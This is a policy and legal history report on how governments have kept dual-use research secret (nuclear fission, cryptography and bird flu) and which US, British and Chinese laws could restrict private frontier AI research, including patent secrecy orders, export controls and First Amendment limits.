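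The best-documented use of the rule on private research concerns SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to develop it further. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that it had classified certain elements of the process (Federal Register, 2001). The method could have made fuel for power stations cheaper, but it could also have helped a country make bombs.

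The owners did not contest the decision, and they had little reason to. The born secret rule restricted who could learn about the technology, but it did not stop the owners from using their invention or a company from selling what it produced. A company that wants to enrich uranium needs the government's permission anyway. In 2012 American regulators licensed a plant in North Carolina that would use the process, despite objections from arms control groups.

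Officials have rarely used this power openly. A 1998 regulation allows only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify privately generated information, and requires a public notice each time. SILEX was the first case under that regulation, and FAS initially described it as the only case ever. FAS corrected this after a current and a former classification official recalled two others, one involving laser fusion research by KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the government told anyone developing a method of separating isotopes to report to it as soon as the method worked. Some private researchers may therefore have accepted restrictions that the public never heard about.

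### Three readings of the history

Grace, Ord and Hatz all draw lessons for AI from these years, but they judge the secrecy differently. The MIRI summary of Grace's study is cautiously favourable. It concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning that they were worth trying given what he knew. It adds that they may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. One was that the Nazis had driven out scientists, several of whom went on to work on the Allied bomb.

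Ord is more sceptical, mainly because Soviet spies obtained so much of what the Americans had withheld from publication. He regards the war as something of a natural experiment, since five major powers tried to develop the bomb. The comparison helps explain why some programmes failed, but it is less useful for understanding how a discovery affects governments in peacetime, because all five were at war or preparing for it.

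Hatz reports that secrecy is contested across the 43 works in the review. One of them argues that it damages an organisation's own decisions and the trust that countries need to cooperate. Hatz also uses the failed plans of 1946 to show that a shock can briefly make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss, such as giving up control of a weapon to an international body. The Soviet rejection suggests that a similar offer on AI would fail if it preserved one country's lead.

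For predicting what governments will fund and conceal, the differences between the two technologies matter a great deal. Fission had several features that AI lacks:

- A bomb needs a scarce material. Separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and a country that stole the design still had to produce the material. A copied AI model is already the finished product.
- The wartime project had a single product, which nobody outside the armed forces wanted.
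- Everyone could tell when it had succeeded. Companies may sell ever more capable AI systems without any one of them showing, as clearly as Hiroshima did, that the goal had been reached.
- Few people controlled what appeared in print. Breit could reach the whole field by writing to journal editors, but AI researchers can publish online without asking an editor.
- The state paid for nearly all the large-scale work, so it could impose secrecy as an employer.
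- After Hiroshima, governments broadly agreed about the danger. They do not agree about AI.

Several of these differences would make a born secret rule harder to apply to AI. Officials could define nuclear information by its connection to a few materials and one kind of weapon, and hardly any business outside the power industry needed it. A law restricting all information about training very capable models would cover the ordinary work of some of the world's largest companies.

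## What did governments do about cryptography and biology?

In the 1970s, academic researchers broke intelligence agencies' near-monopoly on cryptography, the making of codes and ciphers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had no equivalent of the born secret rule, so it tried persuasion, grants and export licences. These slowed the spread of strong encryption products for about twenty years but did not stop the research. In biology, the US government has set limits mostly through its research grants, because it funds much of the work it is worried about.

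### A discovery made twice

Two people exchanging coded messages traditionally need the same key, a secret number that both scrambles and unscrambles the text. Armies could send keys by courier, but this was impractical for businesses that had never dealt with each other. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this problem.

For example, two people could openly agree to use the numbers 5 and 23. The first secretly picks 3, works out 5³, which is 125, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. The second secretly picks 4, works out 5⁴, which is 625, and sends the remainder, which is 4. The first then raises the 4 they received to the power of 3, and the second raises the 10 they received to the power of 4. Both results leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so the two people share a key that neither of them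 sent. An eavesdropper could find these secret numbers by trial and error, but nobody knew a practical way to do so with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, in which anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can unscramble it. A reader needed only a computer and a copy of the paper to use either method.

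Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found both. James Ellis wrote an internal report on the idea in 1970, followed by Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974, according to a history in O'Reilly's online library. Cocks's system was a variant of RSA. GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery. GCHQ released Ellis's two 1970 papers later, when its director gave a speech at MIT (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

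Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of two to six years in public-key cryptography, depending on which part of the discovery is counted. It also kept the idea from people who might have seen more uses for it. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that the British never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He argues that the needs of business did not occur to people who were protecting a military.

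### A letter and two secrecy orders

The US government had helped pay for RSA. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, and the Office of Naval Research jointly supported Rivest's work. NSA reviewers had approved his NSF grant application. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), its wording was too general for the reviewers to spot the threat.

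In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing encryption research could break arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists soon found that he worked for the NSA.

In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a formerly secret history written for the NSA, Johnson (1998) maintains that Meyer acted alone. A Senate committee reached the same conclusion. But Johnson also reports that the agency was already considering using export rules to stop publication, and that Meyer had promoted the idea internally. Meyer seems to have acted without permission on a policy that his superiors had not ruled out.

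Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal, but added that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer thought a tenured professor could better survive a long court case, so Hellman presented their papers while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action.

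The government could stop inventors more easily than authors, because patent applicants have to show it their inventions. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, whose university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason, end date or instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for the "phaserphone", a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

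Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

### Admiral Inman's campaign

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. A panel of senior staff told him he could do nothing, ask for new laws, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate. He tried legislation first. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for anyone who disobeyed. Johnson calls the bill "dead on arrival", because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

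Inman then went to see the academics. At Berkeley he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour, until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and consider how they would deal with the danger. Johnson credits that question with starting a serious discussion of compromises. In January 1979 Inman made the first public speech by any NSA director. He said that some people feared the government had too much control over outside research, but "my concern is that the government has too little".

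According to Wallerstein, the agency worried that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, notice weaknesses in those they already used, or learn how to attack American ones. The United States kept some of its coding machines in service for more than thirty years, so a new theoretical result could make equipment obsolete long before its planned replacement. But Wallerstein also saw a danger in too much secrecy, because American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, and foreign agents might manipulate their data if it was not well encrypted.

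### Review by invitation

The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a study group with NSF money to find a compromise. Its members rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

Under the scheme, the NSA invited researchers to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It could propose changes, cuts or a delay, and was to explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part, and neither authors nor journals had to follow the advice. Davida cast the group's only vote against the scheme. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge about working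 systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Researchers had submitted 25 papers to the NSA by March 1982, according to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), and Wallerstein put the total at about 46 later that year. The NSA objected to only two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Johnson says the agency also once helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

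These figures could mean that very little academic work was dangerous, but researchers with dangerous papers may not have sent them to the NSA. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. It also disliked receiving manuscripts at the same time as the journals, because by then other people already had copies.

The scheme was practical largely because cryptography was such a small field. A few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to read them all. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a doctoral thesis on how governments, companies and researchers contend over new technologies, finds that the NSA turned most of its attention from papers to commercial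 products during the 1980s.

The NSA also tried to influence research by funding it. In 1980 it told the NSF that publishing the likely results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and it suggested funding the projects itself. Adleman feared his work would be classified, so he took NSF money instead. His grant required him to show the NSF any result that might need classifying, and to hold it back for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to those terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest. The NSA then started its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first to apply.

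### Weaker products

The NSA had more success influencing the cryptography that companies sold. In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's approved method for protecting unclassified data. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so cutting eight bits made trying them all 256 times faster. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had weakened the standard. He now says the aim was a cipher strong enough to keep out business rivals, but not a country determined to break it.

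The US government also used export law to control cryptography. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms export rules to publications was unconstitutional, but exporters of encryption devices and software still needed a licence. From 1992 officials readily approved products with keys of up to 40 bits. Searching all possible 56-bit keys takes about 65,000 times as much work as searching all 40-bit keys. Many companies preferred to sell one version everywhere, so the limit also weakened the encryption used in the United States.

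Publications and products became harder to tell apart once people could copy software over the internet. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's full code as a book, because the rules allowed anyone to export books. Courts were also beginning to treat computer code as protected speech, notably in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein.

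In 1993 President Clinton's administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls strongly. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant could combine the halves and listen in. Critics replied that a store of keys would be an obvious target for thieves, and that outsiders could not check a secret algorithm for flaws. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a weakness in the system, and few people ever used the chip.

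Accounts differ on where the technology companies stood. Foley writes that industry leaders supported Clipper because it promised to ease the export rules. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes industry groups working with privacy advocates and technical experts to oppose the government's policies. Both may be right, since a manufacturer with a contract to build the chips had different interests from a software company losing customers abroad.

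Foreign competition made the controls harder to defend. Foreign companies could build American ciphers from published descriptions, and Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 products distributed in 33 countries. Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 his administration let companies export most of it after a single technical review.

Leung concludes that the companies won. But the NSA lost less than it had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the agency could still read more foreign messages than it had predicted. He also said that today he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could protect companies' secrets, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. The NSA still worries about published cryptography, and in 2026 it reportedly asked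 two AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists accepted limits on their own work in 1974, when leading geneticists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their proposals into safety guidelines. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but companies could choose whether to do so.

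Officials became more worried about the misuse of biology after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Leung describes new laws that limited foreign researchers' access to sensitive biological research, as well as softer measures such as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board advises the government on research that could do serious harm if misused, but it cannot forbid publication.

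The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced its hardest case in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had paid for both projects. In December the board asked both teams and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

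The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. Officials could not set up such a system quickly, partly because of export and freedom of information laws. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing the full papers after a delay.

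The authors revised their papers and told the board more, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. In late March the board reversed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*.

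### Control through grants

After this dispute, American officials concentrated on which experiments to fund. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for such proposals.

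On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

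Trump's order also called for a plan to cover research without federal money, which a system based on grants leaves out. Such a system would leave out far more AI research, since frontier labs depend on investors rather than grants.

### Fission, cryptography and biology compared

The table follows the US government's response in each case. For biology it covers the bird flu experiments only.

| | Fission | Cryptography | Biology |
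|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery? | Chemists in Berlin | GCHQ in secret, then academics at Stanford and MIT | Academics in Rotterdam and Wisconsin |
| Was there a physical bottleneck? | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Partly: virus samples, secure laboratories and practical skill |
| What was the first formal action? | A $6,000 payment for research | Secrecy orders on two inventions | A request to leave out experimental details |
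| How long did that approach last? | Just under two years, as a small project | About two months for one order and six for the other | Just over three months |
| What ended it? | Evidence that a bomb needed little uranium | Protests and press coverage | Revised papers and no workable way to share the details |
| What replaced it? | The Manhattan Project, then the born secret rule | Voluntary review and export controls | Conditions on funding |

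Governments' first responses all lasted less than two years, and the policies that replaced them depended on what researchers needed from the state. Building a nuclear bomb required enormous plants, which the state paid for. Cryptographers needed almost nothing to do their research, but companies needed licences to sell products abroad. Virologists needed government grants to do their research.

### Drawing a rule from a few cases

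Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a Harvard study, for the head of the US intelligence agencies' research-funding body. They compared nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and found that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies, such as the post-war plan to put atomic energy under international control. Cryptography and biology fit this pattern less well. Inman's bill, the most drastic proposal for cryptography, failed, while biologists faced a pause in funding.

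Another of their lessons, which applies more widely, is that a government has to both promote and restrain a dual-use technology. In 1946 Britain allowed Rolls-Royce to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for the MiG-15 fighters that British and American forces later faced in Korea. The same tension arose when one American agency promoted a commercial encryption standard while another weakened it, and when the NIH paid for the bird flu experiments before the government's advisers tried to withhold the details.

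Leung tested a more precise theory on the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. It predicts that the state pays for much of the early research, that companies then take over the funding and the innovation, and that the state depends on those companies while trying harder to stop them from spreading the technology abroad. All three cases fitted these predictions. Other predictions fitted less well. For example, cryptography was the only case in which the public turned against companies for selling to the government.

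She also predicted that the state would try harder over time to stop researchers from spreading what they know, and she says cryptography bears this out. But by her own account, the NSA largely gave up on controlling research papers during the 1980s. The prediction fits cryptography better if it refers to companies' products.

Leung's three cases are too few to establish a general rule. If only half of all important technologies followed her pattern, three chosen at random would still all follow it one time in eight. She chose technologies that had high economic and military value and had already matured, rather than a random sample, and took all her evidence from the United States. She added three factors to explain the predictions that failed, such as whether a technology had military origins, and acknowledged that she had too little evidence to test some of their likely effects. Allen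 and Chan's study adds little independent support, since most of its cases overlap with hers.

Leung's 2019 forecast is a better test because it concerned events that had not yet happened. She expected the US government to seek more control over AI through tools such as export controls, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. This counts in her favour, although the government was already tightening controls on technology exports to China when she wrote. Her choice of cases looks less sound in hindsight, because she considered microprocessors but left them out, rating their relevance to security as low.

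## Which laws let a government keep private AI research secret?

An American company that develops an AI training method with its own money can usually publish it, even if the Pentagon objects. The US government can restrict the method mainly when it has paid for the work, when the company applies for a patent, or when the company would share the method with foreigners. Congress could go further by passing an AI version of the born secret rule, which restricts nuclear information from the moment it exists, but the courts might strike such a law down.

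### Classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. An official can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, or if somebody produced it for the government. The official must also be able to describe how disclosure could damage national security. The permitted subjects include cryptology and any science or technology related to national security, so an important AI method would easily qualify. The limit on whose information can be classified protects private companies.

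A company probably does not put its research under government control just by showing it to officials. An earlier White House order, from 1995, defined control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorise can classify information for the first time. Contractors and grant holders who discover something they think needs classifying must protect it and report it to the agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Anyone with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification inside the agency and then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but the order creates no right to go to court. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security".

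### University research

President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), protects much government-funded research from secrecy. It followed a 1982 study which found that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities and open publication. The directive therefore tells agencies to leave "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, they have to classify the work, and they should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

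The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It could in principle protect open research in a corporate laboratory, as Physics Today pointed out, but only if the federal government funded it. A frontier lab's unpublished training methods are neither open nor federally funded, so the directive neither protects nor restricts them.

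The Pentagon repeated the policy in a 2010 memo, promising not to restrict unclassified fundamental research except where federal law required it (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had stressed in a covering memo to the original directive that agencies could still use any power Congress had given them over unclassified information, as Physics Today reported. Those powers include export rules and secrecy orders, so the exception is large. A president could also withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

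### Contract terms

Outside fundamental research, an agency can require secrecy in a contract. A standard Pentagon clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without written approval. A company that signed such a clause would find it hard to complain of censorship. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's review.

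A contract requires secrecy only where its terms say so, so selling the Pentagon a chatbot does not by itself oblige a lab to keep its other discoveries secret. The lab's best chance to object to a broad secrecy clause is before it signs.

### Secrecy orders

Anyone who applies for a US patent has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Patent Office staff show defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that disclosure would be harmful, the commissioner of patents must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* applies this rule even to inventions in which the government has no property interest. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

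The US Patent and Trademark Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of patent secrecy order, which vary in severity. One mainly prevents illegal exports and lets the applicant use the technical data widely. Another requires the applicant to treat the data like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither type.

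The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures for five years:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports in *Your patent sucks* that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors. New orders rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024, but none of the increase came from orders on private inventors. The navy and air force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, its first in that period.

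The figures do not show how many orders concern AI. The list of subjects that trigger a review is secret, according to the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The last version the government released in full dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

An applicant who wants a secrecy order lifted can petition the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the relevant defence agency for a decision. The office expects about five petitions a year. The applicant can also appeal to the secretary of commerce or ask for compensation.

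Inventors have rarely succeeded in challenging secrecy orders in court. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the air force over a secrecy order and argued that it violated their right to free speech. By then the government had lifted the order, so the judge refused to hear the free speech argument. The Damnjanovics settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Nestor describes this as a trap, because inventors can hardly discuss an invention in court while an order is in force, and lose their free speech claim once it ends.

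An AI company can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Frontier labs already keep many training methods as trade secrets, which need no application. American law also lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later, by which time a secrecy order would achieve little.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". This rule matters to AI labs because they employ many foreign researchers.

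According to Just Security, the department can require a licence without first publishing a rule, by privately "informing" a single company that it needs one, and has often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 it notified Anthropic this way, in a letter about two of the company's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on both a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies.

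Lawyers disagree about whether this was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's authority plausible. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, export control experts said that companies mostly provide AI through remote access, which the regulations do not control. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is also doubtful that letting someone use a model "releases" it in the legal sense, and the department could have added the models to its list of controlled items instead.

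These doubts concern customers who send questions to a model on a company's servers. A company could not rely on them to give a foreign engineer the weights or an unpublished algorithm, because the engineer would then have the technology itself.

Challenging a decision is difficult. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other agencies, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The 2018 Act also exempts such decisions from the law that usually governs court review of agency actions, so a company would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

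The controls are much weaker against publication because the regulations exempt information that is freely available to the public. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a method to one of its own engineers, but not to post it online.

### The Defense Production Act

Mark and Scher doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act to keep research secret, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. The Act gives government orders priority, restricts the hoarding of scarce materials, and lets the government demand information from companies.

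Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Defense Production Act might let the president tell cloud companies to favour customers whom the government has vetted. Advanced chips might count as scarce under the Act, but model weights do not, since anyone who has them can copy them. Biden relied on the Act in his 2023 executive order on AI, and nobody had challenged that in court before Trump revoked the order. Even so, Mark and Scher consider the legal risk too high for officials to depend on the Act. It may be more useful for controlling who has chips than what researchers say.

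| Power | Unpublished algorithm | Paper | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | If the government owns, commissioned or controls it | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Contract terms | If the contract covers the work | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Secrecy order | If a patent application describes it | If it would disclose the invention | Rarely, since patent applications do not normally include weights |
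| Export control | Against disclosure to foreigners | Not if the company makes it public | Unless the company releases them openly |
| Defense Production Act | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

### Why AI has no born secret rule

The "born secret" rule covers private nuclear research because Congress defined the rule by subject and made no exception for private work. Congress has never passed such a rule for AI, and the president cannot create one alone by broadening the executive order on classification, which applies only to information with a link to the government.

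The nuclear rule could still affect an AI company. If one of its models produced a design for a nuclear bomb, the rule would presumably cover the design, but not the company's method for training the model.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to give an agency explicit power over privately produced AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that tried to classify AI research under an older, vaguer law would probably lose in court.

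The new law would need to define what is secret, set penalties for disclosure, and provide a way to release information once it was no longer dangerous. The definition would be the hardest part, because the same training method might improve both a missile and a customer service chatbot.

The law would also have to let the agency act quickly. An important new rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and then a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take seven or eight months, on top of the time needed to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive most of them for AI, because a list of dangerous methods could be out of date before it took effect.

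### Three cases about free speech

Even a clearly written law might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens.

In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test that a secrecy law for AI would have to pass. The words come from Stewart's separate opinion rather than the court's short ruling, so a later court could choose a more lenient test.

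The government won a prior restraint in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that the right to free speech was worth little to people killed in a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born secret rule was constitutional. A judge asked to suppress an AI paper might have only forecasts of the harm it could cause, whereas the effects of hydrogen bombs were already known in 1979.

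The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish it. A district judge agreed that his code was speech. In 1999 an appeals court also held that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected as speech, but it did not extend this protection to object code, which computers run. The court later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime, so *Bernstein* does not bind other courts.

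### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher apply the distinction in *Bernstein* to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them as text and discuss them with one another, though a company's algorithm may get less protection than an academic's. Weights are more like object code, since a model may have trillions of them and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person.

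They therefore expect courts to treat a law classifying AI research as a prior restraint. The government would need hard evidence of the danger, and in 2025 they thought there was none comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. Today the government would have a better case for some subjects. After Anthropic's model found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in April 2026, a judge might accept that publishing a method for finding them was dangerous. A general improvement in training would be much harder to suppress on those grounds.

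A requirement to get permission before releasing weights would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept one if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software based on what it does. For example, they upheld a prosecution over the export of software that simulates nuclear reactors.

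Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, so their doubts that courts would uphold it are more persuasive than the same doubts from an AI company.

Other scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment reaches. Eugene Volokh emphasises that it protects listeners as well as speakers, and that the Supreme Court has applied it even to foreign propaganda. On that view, a ban on releasing a model might violate the rights of people who want to read its output, even if its weights are not speech. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. If he is right, the government could restrict models more easily, but a researcher's paper would still be human speech. Robert Bork argued in 1971 that the Constitution protects only political speech, not scientific work. His reading would remove most of the constitutional obstacle to classifying AI research, but courts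 have not accepted it.

Nestor is even more doubtful than Mark and Scher about silencing private researchers. She questions how a court could uphold a secrecy order against an inventor whose idea never belonged to the government when newspapers could print the government's own classified documents. She accepts that some threats would justify an order, and that the Invention Secrecy Act as a whole may be constitutional. But the Act has been in force since 1952 without a court settling whether it is. A secrecy law for AI could also stay in force for decades despite weak constitutional grounds if the people it silenced could not get a court hearing.

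### A training method the Pentagon wants

Suppose a company finds a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power, and the Pentagon wants to keep the method from China.

If a company makes a discovery under a defence contract, the Pentagon has a strong legal case for keeping it secret. An official can classify the information because the company produced it for the government, and the contract probably forbids publication anyway. If the company makes the discovery with its own money while selling the Pentagon something unrelated, neither the power to classify nor the contract clearly covers it.

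If a company applies for a patent on an AI method, the Pentagon can ask for a secrecy order. The company could probably keep using the method, but it could not publish it and could share it only as far as the order allowed. Withdrawing the application would not lift the order, because the order covers the invention and not just the application.

If the company employs foreigners, the Commerce Department can try to require a licence before they learn the method. This could seriously disrupt the company's research, particularly if one of those employees invented the method. The company would then have a perverse reason to publish, since export rules do not apply to public information.

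If it does none of these things, officials have no clear power to stop it. They could offer to buy the method or pay for further work under a contract with secrecy terms. They could also simply ask. A lab that wants government contracts or help with electricity may well agree, and it could not challenge a request in court as it could an order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked labs to pause encryption research, but it mentions no legal power and says it is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

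### Britain and China

British law also does not restrict most private research. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers officials and government contractors. The Patents Act lets officials prohibit the publication of a patent application that could harm national security or public safety, much like an American secrecy order. Britain has been more open about the technologies it watches for. Nestor notes that Britain released its 2008 list with few deletions, while the American government blacked out almost all of its 2009 list.

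Ministers can also restrict transfers of technology abroad, though the Export Control Act 2002 limits their power to interfere with ordinary scientific communication. Parliament would face a lower legal barrier than Congress to passing a "born secret" rule for AI, because British judges can declare that an Act violates the right to free expression but cannot strike it down.

China's government has broader powers. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information about science and technology, plausibly including a private lab's research. A company also needs a security check before seeking a foreign patent on something invented in China. Chinese courts cannot overturn a law for restricting speech, so a lab that disagreed with a secrecy decision would have to persuade the officials who made it or their superiors.

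## How much secrecy has been imposed on frontier AI so far?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models, and the company withdrew both for 19 days. This is the only publicly known legal order against a frontier model. Most of the secrecy around frontier AI comes from companies that stopped publishing for their own reasons, or that agreed to official requests they could probably have refused. The government has published little about these requests.

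### Why the labs stopped publishing

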